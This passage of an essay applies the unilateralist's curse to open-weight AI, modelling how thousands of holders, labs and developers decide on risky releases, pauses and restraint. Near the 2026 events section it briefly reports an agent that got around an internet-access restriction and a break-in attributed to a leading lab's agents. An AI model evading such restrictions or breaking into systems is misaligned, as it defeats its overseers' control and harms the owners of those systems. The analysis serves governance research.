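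Even if every holder did this perfectly, the results would be mediocre. As the number of holders grows, the chance that somebody carries out a harmful initiative approaches 42%, and the chance that nobody carries out a good one approaches 19%. Demanding more certainty reduces the first error but increases the second. If holders acted only when the initiative was at least 70% likely to be good, a large group would carry out 12% of harmful initiatives but miss 69% of good ones.

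The table compares this with other ways in which 5,000 holders could decide.

| How 5,000 holders decide | Harmful initiatives carried out | Good initiatives missed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on their own light | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Everyone acts on green 0.04% of the time | 42% | 19% |
| One holder, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% |
| Fifteen randomly chosen holders vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |
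| All 5,000 vote | almost 0% | almost 0% |

If harmful and good initiatives are equally common, and mistakes about either kind are equally bad, perfectly rational holders who don't communicate would do worse than one holder chosen at random.

The equilibrium also depends heavily on the number of holders. If the 5,000 holders thought there were only 500 of them, each would act on green about ten times too often, and the group would carry out 99.6% of harmful initiatives. If they thought there were 50,000, the group would miss 85% of good initiatives.

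The bell-curve model gave much better results because a very high estimate is strong evidence in that model, and someone in a large group is likely to have one if the initiative is good. In the lights model, a holder who sees a green light has only the same weak evidence as thousands of others. The lights model is probably the better guide to most decisions about open-weight AI. Many people have opinions about whether publishing a given AI model would do more good than harm, but it's hard to see how any of them could have evidence strong enough to outweigh everyone else's doubts.

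Both models assume that everyone decides at once. Holders would decide at different times, but this may not matter much. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the counterintuitive predictions about juries also hold when jurors vote one after another. A holder who notices, six months after a release, that nobody has taken an obvious step should still ask why. If many others have probably considered the step, their inaction is some evidence that it is a bad idea.

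### Leaving the decision to the group

The third route requires holders to change only their behaviour, not their beliefs, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In their simplest example, the tallest person able to carry out the initiative decides whether to do so, and nobody else acts. If height is unrelated to judgment, this rule removes the bias completely, because the group makes one decision instead of many. It doesn't correct the tallest person's mistakes, though. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt it, and 5,000 strangers couldn't follow it because they wouldn't know who was tallest.

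A majority vote also corrects individual mistakes. In the lights example, fifteen randomly chosen voters are enough to make errors rare, although real voters would make some of the same mistakes.

Deciding who may vote is harder than counting the votes, because there is no list of holders to choose from. A person with a capable model could invent hundreds of holders and vote on behalf of all of them. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate a further problem with five nations that could each cool the earth. Four agree to respect a vote, while the fifth wants to take part but plans to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that excluding the fifth nation might be fair and might encourage others to respect the result. But the excluded nation could still cool the earth.

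Under another of the proposed norms, for cases where no vote is possible, an actor goes ahead only if it believes that most of those able to act would vote in favour. This needs no communication, but people tend to assume that others agree with them. Suppose half of a holder's own error carries over into its guess about the majority's view. The even-odds value for 5,000 holders is then −1.82, compared with −3.64 without the correction. To do as well as five uncorrected labs, holders would have to keep the share of error that carries over below about 31%. This is a more realistic goal than choosing the right random number out of 2,300, and a holder could get closer to it by reading what critics have written.

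A rule that lets one dissenter decide may also discourage discussion. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) quotes Timothy Feddersen as saying that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Holders who can act alone have even less need to persuade anyone, and asking for objections can only delay them.

### When a few holders don't comply

All these results assume that everyone follows the norm. But a small share of the 5,000 holders might never have heard of it, or might reject it, and go ahead whenever their own estimate is above zero. Those who comply add almost nothing to the risk, so the total risk would be about the same as if the holders who don't comply were the only ones.

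| Share of holders who comply | Exceptions | Even-odds value | Chance of action at −1 | Chance of action at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | −3.64 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 500 | −2.99 | over 99.9% | 49% |
| 99% | 50 | −2.20 | over 99.9% | 6.5% |
| 99.9% | 5 | −1.13 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 99.98% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 0.1% |

At 99% compliance, the norm makes the worst initiatives much rarer but has almost no effect on one worth −1. At 99.9%, it only reduces the risk to the level posed by five labs that don't correct for the curse.

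Persuading the last few holders matters most. Persuading the first 4,500 moves the even-odds value by 0.65, while persuading four of the last five moves it by 1.13.

Holders who follow the norm can't make up for those who don't by being even more cautious. They also have less reason to hold back if they expect someone else to go ahead anyway, especially if they would lose money or recognition by holding back. So even a norm that nearly everyone follows could break down.

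The table treats the holders who ignore a norm of caution as a random sample, which is optimistic. They are likely to be bolder than average or more confident in their own judgment. Holders might also accept the norm in general but ignore it when they feel sure that a particular initiative is good. Those who ignored it would then be the people with the highest estimates, and the norm would have no effect. About 99.87% of holders who don't correct for the curse would decline an initiative worth −3 because they judge it to be harmful, so seeing nearly everyone hold back is poor evidence that a norm is working.

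The exceptions are more dangerous if their errors have heavy tails. Suppose the errors of 50 exceptions have the same standard deviation as before but follow a t distribution, which has heavier tails. The chance that at least one of them carries out an initiative worth −3 rises from 6.5% to 29%, and for an initiative worth −5 it rises from 0.001% to 8%.

They may also make larger errors, because someone who ignores the norm probably ignores other advice too. If the standard deviation of their errors is also doubled, the even-odds value for these 50 people is −4.65. That is worse than the −3.64 for 5,000 uncorrected holders whose errors follow the original bell curve. A few dozen badly informed people can be more dangerous than thousands of ordinary ones, and a norm that works only on reasonable people would not affect them.

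### Do people reason this way?

Experiments on juries offer some encouragement. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put people in groups of three or six and gave each of them private information about which of two states was true. Some groups needed a majority for the equivalent of a conviction, and others needed unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their own information indicated innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. They behaved as if they understood that their vote would matter only when everyone else had voted to convict.

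*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that such results suggest people behave quite rationally in various contexts. But the jurors knew exactly how large their group was and faced a clearly defined problem. Auction experiments better test whether people adjust to the number of other people involved, and their results are less encouraging.

*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes the first of these experiments, which Bazerman and Samuelson ran with MBA students in 1983. The students bid for the value of jars filled with coins or paper clips, without knowing that each jar was worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The groups ranged from 4 to 26 bidders. Students in larger groups should have bid more cautiously, but group size had no significant effect on individual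 bids. Winning bids did rise with the number of bidders, and a few very high bids strongly affected the average winning bid.

Kagel and Levin tested whether experience would help bidders avoid the winner's curse. They gave each bidder a private estimate that was off by no more than a known amount, and showed everyone all the bids and the true value after each round. Inexperienced bidders still lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine, when theory predicted a profit of $1.90, and 40% of them went bankrupt. Professional bidders from the construction industry also fell for the curse.

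Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, report that more experienced bidders learned to avoid the winner's curse, but only in small groups. In auctions with three or four bidders, they made an average profit of $4.32, compared with a predicted $7.48. When the same people bid in groups of six or seven, they lost $0.54 on average, compared with a predicted profit of $4.82. They bid more aggressively in the larger groups, when they should have bid more cautiously.

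The adjustment the bidders needed to make was fairly small. To break even, each had to subtract 60% of the maximum error from their estimate when there were four bidders, and 75% when there were seven. The same formula gives 99.96% for 5,000. The bidders had practised for money, with immediate feedback, and still failed to adjust when their number roughly doubled. Holders used to a world of five labs would need to adjust to a thousandfold increase.

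Bidders in an auction may raise their bids to beat a rival, even when they understand the winner's curse. Holders who care only about the common good have no such motive.

Evidence from real auctions shows how much it matters to know the number of bidders. Kagel and Levin describe a 1987 study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, who found that in early American auctions of offshore oil leases, average profits were negative when seven or more companies bid. They preferred the explanation that companies had expected fewer rivals, since most tracts attracted fewer than six bids. The companies may have lowered their bids by the right amount for the number of rivals they expected and still lost money. Holders of an open-weight model would know much less than those companies did about how many others there were.

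In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. People with a shared goal but different information decided whether to make a risky event happen. Some experiments were economic games with members of the public, while others presented hypothetical scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers.

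People acted too often. Many went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. A dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome sometimes led people to decline an initiative that seemed good, but it usually wasn't strong enough to offset the excessive action. Lewis and colleagues found that it reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and those people knew the stakes were high.

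This result matters a good deal for the near-tie. The heads of five labs are few and have every reason to know that the stakes are high, so fear of blame might restrain them somewhat. Thousands of holders wouldn't be a small group, and many of them might not know how high the stakes are. Releasing the weights could therefore weaken people's natural caution while increasing the number who need it.

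### What could carry a norm among strangers

Individuals may not need to reason correctly if institutions correct for the curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts Bostrom and colleagues' argument but thinks society already manages the problem in many areas. He notes that a single city could probably afford to release sulphate aerosols, but it seems very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. We expect long, tedious negotiations instead, which also force the parties to share information.

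Some institutions benefit from overconfidence. If a computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects, the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing is designed to catch the dangers. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, although most of those ideas fail.

Armstrong makes three exceptions, for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three, so his reply supports extra caution with research-capable models. A holder who publishes a dangerous model or discovery also doesn't pass it to a later stage of testing, as happens with the malaria drug in his example.

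Armstrong adds that small companies need to worry about the curse less than large ones, because governments can more easily regulate a small company's products after release. Open weights reverse this, because a government has more control over a large company's service than over a file that a hobbyist has already shared.

If holders in each country defer to national law, the number of independent decisions falls from thousands to perhaps 200. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the country that judges the initiative most favourably is then the most likely to allow it. In the basic model, the even-odds value for 200 actors is −2.70, which is better than the −3.64 for thousands but still far from the −1.13 for five.

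Licences could apply across borders. A developer could, for example, require anyone who plans to publish a stronger version of its model to announce the plan and wait thirty days for objections. Enforcing this against anonymous holders would be very difficult, and Meta's ban on military use shows that a licence doesn't stop users who are willing to ignore it. But the curse concerns well-meaning people, some of whom would respect a reasonable condition without the threat of punishment. Many may not know about the curse, and they could learn of it from the licence. A licence would be least likely to restrain holders who were convinced that an initiative was extremely valuable, because they could easily persuade themselves that breaking the licence was justified.

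A voluntary norm among scientific journals may have worked. In the early 2000s, two published studies raised fears that they could help people develop biological weapons. One modified a mousepox virus and the other built a poliovirus from scratch. A group of journals then agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice about them. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped to lift the curse. Journals later used the procedure for research that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

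This norm had two advantages that holders lack. There were few enough journals to reach an agreement, and scientists needed journals to publish their work. A holder can upload a file to any site that will accept it. If nearly all holders relied on about twenty large hosting sites, similar rules on those sites could reduce the number of decisions to twenty, with an even-odds value of −1.82. But the most permissive site would then attract the uploads that the others refused, and holders could use file-sharing networks, which don't need a host.

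The best way to spread a norm might be to build it into the models, since every holder has a model. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that AI developers should design systems to take part in collective decisions instead of optimising alone. One reason is that nobody can reliably foresee how a society will respond to a new intervention. Another is that a solution imposed by one party lacks legitimacy even if that party's predictions are right. The second reason favours consultation over private discounting, because even a holder who discounts perfectly is still deciding for everyone else.

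A model built along these lines could pause before publishing research or stronger weights and ask the holder how many others could do the same, and why they haven't. It could suggest ten people outside the holder's usual circle to consult, or do the discounting calculation that people find difficult. Unlike a rule posted on a forum, these checks would reach holders who don't read forums and have never heard of the curse.

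The advice would have to come at the right moments. If a model urged consultation before every minor experiment, users would soon ignore the advice or remove the behaviour. A mistake in the advice would also affect thousands of decisions. Asking ten copies of the same model is a poor substitute for asking ten people, because the copies share many errors.

The larger problem is that holders can change their own copies. Those most impatient to go ahead are the most likely to remove the advice, and if only 1% of 5,000 holders did so, 50 would be working without it. Developers might be able to make the advice harder to remove, but they would have to do so before releasing the weights.

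## Voluntary restraint by leading labs when open-weight holders are months behind

Until open-weight models catch up, only a few closed labs can take the most dangerous steps in AI research. Those labs could hold back, and many people who work there want the industry to slow down. But if thousands of holders will be able to take the same steps a few months later, holding back might achieve very little. This objection is called the replaceability argument:

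1. Others will soon be able to take the step.
2. At least one of them will.
3. The harm will be the same whoever does it.
4. So a lab that holds back gains nothing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply put the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers. But he also calls on the labs to slow down in the same essay, so he evidently thinks some kinds of restraint are worthwhile.

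The argument applies only to one-shot harms, since a lab that holds back always reduces a cumulative one.

### How often one lab's restraint matters

An actor is *pivotal* if its choice changes the outcome. When any one actor can take a step alone, a lab's restraint is pivotal only if nobody else goes ahead. If there are N actors, and each of the others independently goes ahead with probability p, the chance of this is

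(1 − p)^(N − 1)

If each of the other actors independently has a 1% chance of going ahead, one lab's restraint decides the outcome 96% of the time among five actors. Among 5,000, about 50 of the others go ahead on average, and the chance that none of them does is far below one in a billion billion. The lab's restraint would decide the outcome even half the time only if each of the others had about a one in 7,200 chance of going ahead.

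A fixed 1% doesn't reflect the fact that fewer people go ahead with a step that looks terrible. The next table instead gives the chance, under the basic model, that one actor's restraint is pivotal. In the last column, actors' thresholds for going ahead also vary as much as their errors.

| True value | 5 actors | 5,000 actors | 5,000 actors with varying thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
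| −3 | 99.5% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| −4 | over 99.9% | 85% | almost 0% |
| −5 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 36% |

So the second premise is strongest for moderately harmful steps and weakest for the worst ones, which hardly anybody would take by mistake. A lab considering something catastrophic can't assume that another well-meaning actor would do it anyway. But this depends on errors following a bell curve. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier calculations, holding back from an initiative worth −5 would be pivotal only about 0.03% of the time among 5,000 actors. A few malicious holders would also be enough to make the premise true.

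### How long a pause would last

Restraint can also fail over time. If each of N actors breaks a pause at a rate r, the average time until the first break is 1/(N × r). At a rate of 1% a month, that is 20 months for five actors and 0.02 months, or about 15 hours, for 5,000.

Suppose five labs agree to pause and an open-weight model reaches the same capability six months later. The pause lasts 5.2 months on average, slightly less than the lag, because one of the labs sometimes breaks it before the open-weight model catches up. If the lag is twelve months, the pause lasts nine months. The lag is therefore roughly the upper limit on how long a pause lasts.

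Persuading the holders to be more patient barely changes this. If each of the 5,000 defected at a tenth of the previous rate, the first defection would come, on average, about six days after release instead of 15 hours. To match the five labs' average of 20 months before the first defection, each holder would have to defect only once in about 8,300 years.

The wait for the first defection would be longer if few holders could take the step. If only 50 had enough computing power to run a dangerous self-improvement loop, the wait would average two months. Added to a six-month lag, that would be useful, but the pause would still be short.

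The lag may also depend on what the leading labs do, because open-weight developers learn partly by distilling better models. In its position on open weights, Anthropic argues that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but can't make them equal or superior. If that is right, developers who rely on distillation would slow down once they had no better models to copy. Suppose they are six months behind and would progress half as fast on their own. They could still easily reach the level at which the labs stopped if the labs' models were available, but the next six months' worth of progress would take them a year.

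A lab has a reason to stop before it builds a capability, not just before it sells it. Once a stronger model exists, others can learn from its outputs or steal its weights, and they can infer from its existence that the approach works.

Governments can affect the lag too, so the first premise is partly a prediction about policy. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claims that stricter controls on chip exports and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its competitors, so this estimate deserves some suspicion.

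### What a few months are worth

Restraint can still reduce harm even if somebody is certain to act eventually. If each month of preparation reduced the eventual harm by 3%, a six-month delay would reduce it by about 17%.

Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if labs spent the time on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend). When people proposed pausing AI in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time. The models of the day weren't capable of acting coherently in the world or of much deception, so researchers could learn little from them about the risks of later systems.

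When open-weight holders are only months behind, a pause gives leading labs months for safety research, rather than a year or two. A lab that uses the pause to make its own model safer doesn't reduce the risk from holders who remove the safeguards from theirs. The research would help more if open-weight developers adopted it and their users had no reason to undo the safety changes.

Preparing the rest of the world is a better use of the time, because it protects people no matter who acts. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model looked for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic reports that the project found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks, so many that fixing flaws became harder than finding them. If the software's owners fix those flaws before holders get a similarly capable model, the holders will find fewer to exploit. Because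 the project needed a model that could find the flaws, it supports holding back release more than holding back development.

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If labs mistakenly hold back a good step, people go without its benefits in the meantime, and they lose more if the pause succeeds in delaying that step.

### Would a careful lab do the same harm?

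The third premise is plausible for some steps and wrong for others. If a lab and a hobbyist publish the same discovery, readers learn the same thing from both. But if each runs many research agents, the lab can afford better monitoring, stronger containment and staff who notice when something goes wrong. The lab may also run far more agents, though, and the break-in at Hugging Face came from a leading lab.

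Differences between developers are central to Amodei's case for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and how willing they are to hold a model back. On this view, the third premise is false, but that gives a careful lab a reason to go ahead.

A careful lab that goes first reduces the total risk only if its success is likely enough to stop less careful holders from trying. Suppose the lab has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the later holders together have a 10% chance. If the lab's success would stop the holders from trying, going ahead reduces the total risk from 10% to 2%. If they would try anyway, it raises the risk to 11.8%. With these numbers, the lab should go ahead only if it has more than about an 18% chance of preventing the holders' attempt.

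It is hard to see how a lab could prevent an experiment that thousands of holders are able to attempt. The lab might build defences that make the holders' models harmless, or persuade a government to stop the holders. Running the experiment first wouldn't stop them, because a holder who wants to run it can still do so afterwards.

Amodei also thinks that a careful lab influences the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

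Zvi, the blogger called thezvi earlier, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is encouraging rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the race. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

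Neither side's argument extends well to holders of open-weight models. A rival lab may copy a practice that attracts staff and customers because it competes with Anthropic for them, but an anonymous person with a downloaded model isn't recruiting and lacks that incentive.

### If it makes no difference, why do it?

The replaceability argument weakens the case for acting as much as the case for restraint. If somebody else would bring about the same outcome anyway, a lab that goes ahead can't take credit for the benefits.

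Let q be the chance that the lab's choice is pivotal. Compared with holding back, going ahead with a one-shot initiative is worth q × V* to everyone. If V* is negative, having thousands of other actors can bring this value very close to zero, but never above it. Any reason to go ahead must then come from something else, such as profit, prestige or a belief that the lab would do less harm than whoever came next.

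The earlier formula for self-interest shows how powerful a small private gain can become. An actor with a private gain of b, who gives everyone's losses a weight of w, now goes ahead if

b + w × q × V* > 0

In the earlier example, a holder who stood to gain $1,000 would accept up to $10,000 of harm if they were certain to be pivotal, and up to $10 million if they had a one in a thousand chance of being pivotal.

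The principle of conformity also starts from a lab's small chance of being pivotal, but it recommends restraint, because a lab that discounts its own estimate asks why nobody else would have acted. A lab that uses that small chance as an excuse to go ahead ignores this question.

### Restraint when people feel replaceable

Experiments suggest that people become less restrained when their own choice is less likely to decide the outcome. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) asked people whether they would accept money in exchange for the killing of mice. In one condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the main condition, people decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if at least one person accepted the money.

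A significantly larger share of people agreed to kill mice when they were in groups. Falk and Szech's *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, an earlier version of the paper, also reports that people became steadily more willing to kill as they felt less pivotal, and that many more mice died overall.

Two effects combined to kill more mice. The first was that any one person in a group could decide to kill the mouse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people would agree to kill a mouse when deciding alone. If the same share agreed in groups of eight, at least one person would agree in 57% of groups, so 57% of the mice would die instead of 10%. The second effect was that being in a group raised the share of people who agreed. If that share rose to 20% in this example, 83% of the mice would die.

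Participants in this experiment were weighing money against a harm, not judging whether killing mice was good for everyone, so the result is better evidence about self-interest than about the unilateralist's curse. The groups of eight were also much smaller than the population of model holders. But the experiment directly tests the psychology behind the replaceability argument, and the argument appears to sway people.

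Restraint at the leading labs could weaken before anyone publishes a dangerous model. If the staff of five labs expect thousands of holders to have the same capability by next year, they may already feel that their own restraint is pointless. Suppose this raised each lab's chance of abandoning restraint from 1% to 3% a month. The first lab would then do so after about seven months on average instead of 20, even though there were still only five labs.

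### GPT-2 in 2019

The AI industry faced this argument in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs and, at 1.5 billion parameters, was small by today's standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company withheld the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses. OpenAI released a much smaller model instead and called this approach an experiment in responsible disclosure.

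Connor Leahy, a student, then trained his own version. It took about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips that, according to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He eventually decided not to publish the weights.

Leahy explained part of his reasoning in another post, *Addendum*. He accepted that his model would have less impact than OpenAI's, but thought somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better one and save a good deal of computing power. He added that a release "would undermine my overall message either way".

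Leahy's first reason was to delay the next step by not making it easier. His second was to set an example. A person who publicly refuses to act can make others less likely to act, an effect the simple formula for being pivotal leaves out because it treats everyone's choice as independent. But his restraint was only partial. He published his code and instructions for building the training data, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat his work.

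In August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of their own replication of GPT-2. They argued in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too* that OpenAI's strategy of delaying release relied on the model being difficult to replicate. They also wanted others to be able to build on their replication. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November.

OpenAI's decision gained about six months before somebody else released a comparable model, and Leahy's gained much less. The case involved only three known actors and fits the replaceability argument well. It is weaker evidence about whether the delay was worthwhile, because GPT-2 did no great harm once it was public. If it had been dangerous, six months of warning could have been valuable.

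The comparison with today is also imperfect because a student could replicate GPT-2 in a week, but hardly anyone can now train a rival to the leading models. Kimi K3 has about 1,900 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The difficulty of training makes the labs' restraint more effective than OpenAI's was in 2019, until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model and others no longer need to train their own.

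### What the labs did in 2026

The labs spent much of 2026 arguing over whether any of them should slow down alone. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This condition builds the replaceability argument into the policy. If the labs are nearly tied, Anthropic might never meet it.

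In June, Anthropic warned that a slowdown that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described the statement as urging an industry-wide pause, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic wanted everyone to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, from another article, the company's remark that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is".

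"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July by employees of the leading companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Asking for those tools does not commit the signatories to slowing down. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Clark, who also signed, says the signatories included senior people from all the major Western labs.

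It is unclear what a slowdown would mean for open-weight developers. A post written on Anthropic's behalf and archived by The Code says the company would prefer to control the pace of the best models without constraining those that are catching up. It acknowledges that this would hurt the leading labs' business and help challengers, including open-weight ones.

Voluntary restraint by the leading labs answers the accusation that Anthropic wants to hold back its competitors, but it would shorten the lag between their models and open-weight ones. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind and the leaders halve their pace. If the followers kept up their previous speed, they would catch up after a year. From then on, slowing the leaders further would have little effect on what holders could do. The followers might slow down too if they rely on copying the leaders, so the plan's success depends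 heavily on how much of their progress comes from distillation.

OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of its training in August, and in September it stopped more after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. The replaceability argument is a weak objection to pauses like these. If a lab's agents are breaking into other people's computers, stopping them prevents that harm even if another company's agents later do the same.

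### Pacing the frontier

Amodei's September essay went further than the July letter. Amodei defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training altogether. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
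- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same in a reply reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). But Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting others observe a company isn't the same as slowing it down. The second step, which would slow the companies down, requires the American government to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can negotiate.

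Inspection could still make a later agreement easier. Two labs that would both prefer to pause might keep going because neither can tell whether the other has stopped. Evaluators inside both labs could confirm to each that the other had paused. This would not work for thousands of holders, most of whom have no office where an evaluator could work.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race that distinguishes this problem of trust from a worse one, in which the follower speeds up to take advantage of the leader's pause. In the model, the second problem ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. The article criticises Amodei for concentrating on chips. Sharing evidence about incidents might change the mind of a single follower, but if there were thousands, persuading most of them wouldn't be enough.

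Amodei favours regulation because it would also cover American companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also criticises his essay for not mentioning open-source models, and argues that his proposals would protect established companies from competition with them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but observes that Anthropic is currently winning it, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

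Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes the opposite law. Any model that a company offers to the public would have to be open-weight from the day it is released. Gold thinks this would slow the race, and it presumably would, since companies would find it harder to recover the cost of a model that anyone could copy. But the lag between closed and open releases would disappear, and every capability that reached the public would immediately have thousands of holders. Internal models would be exempt, so a lab could keep its best model private and use it for research.

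### Who took part

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's essay, but the governments whose help it needed did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic.

On 29 September, Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The Chinese companies behind Kimi, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models, did not sign it.

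Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the main training run would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

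According to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic might extend the training delay if the safety work isn't good enough by January. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses an advanced new model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require that wait to be 60 to 90 days.

The six-week delay shows that a leading lab will accept some loss without waiting for its rivals. Amodei says the top American companies are often only a few months apart, and he puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. The delay is about a quarter of the lower figure. Anthropic could lose ground to OpenAI, but the delay alone probably wouldn't let an open-weight developer overtake it.

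Anthropic's use of the time matters more than the time itself. Some of its work is making its weights harder to steal, and the company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems. A thief who published the weights of a research-capable model would eliminate the lag, so preventing this is valuable even if open-weight developers will catch up within a year.

Restraint is harder to sustain when it exposes a company's secrets. Zvi writes that the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is a poor sign for stricter promises, since giving evaluators that access is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

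Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi thinks America's lead is large enough to make that worry manageable. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. A government could at least list those parties while only a few companies have a capability, but that becomes impossible once somebody publishes the weights.

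## Deciding before release, while few can still decide

The decision to publish a model's weights is the last one that a few people can make for thousands. Before publication, a government that wants developers to wait can find them, because they work for a small number of companies with offices, staff and very large electricity bills, but afterwards it would have to find every holder.

Bostrom and colleagues mention a similar choice about gene drives, which make nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene. A gene drive could stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but it might also reduce genetic diversity or help saboteurs. One person acting alone can release an altered mosquito or publish instructions for making one. Publishing a model's weights is like publishing the instructions, since it gives many other people a dangerous choice they didn't have before.

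Most of the paper's advice is for people who already face such a choice. But Bostrom and colleagues add that there may be a moral reason to build institutions that make these situations less likely. Rules about releasing weights could do that.

### The most willing developer sets the date

Suppose ten developers could each publish a comparable research-capable model. Each judges separately whether publishing would do more good than harm, and a single release would give everybody a copy. This is the unilateralist's curse with ten actors instead of 5,000. In the basic model, the even-odds value is −1.50 for ten actors, compared with −3.64 for 5,000. The chance that at least one of the ten would publish is 82% for a model worth −1, but only 1.3% for a model worth −3.

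The real number of developers may be smaller still. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models and says most such models are Chinese. For four developers, the even-odds value would be −1.00.

The curse also affects the timing of a release that everybody expects to make eventually. Suppose each of ten developers wants to test its model for somewhere between zero and twelve months, with every length equally likely. They want to wait six months on average, but the most impatient wants to wait only 1.1 months on average, and its release gives everyone access to a model.

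Developers may also share a mistake. To judge a release, they must predict what thousands of strangers will do with the model, and picturing a typical user is misleading because the most optimistic one decides. If all ten developers overlooked a harm of 1 for this reason, the even-odds value for releasing the model would fall from −1.50 to −2.50.

Comparing a new model with existing ones can also let one bold developer lower the standard for everyone else. Many developers consider what Zhang calls marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already obtain. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model that adds no danger protects nobody. But the added danger can compound over a series of releases. If each developer is willing to publish a model 10% more dangerous than the worst one available, ten releases in a row could make the worst model about 2.6 times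 as dangerous.

### Nine developers agree and one does not

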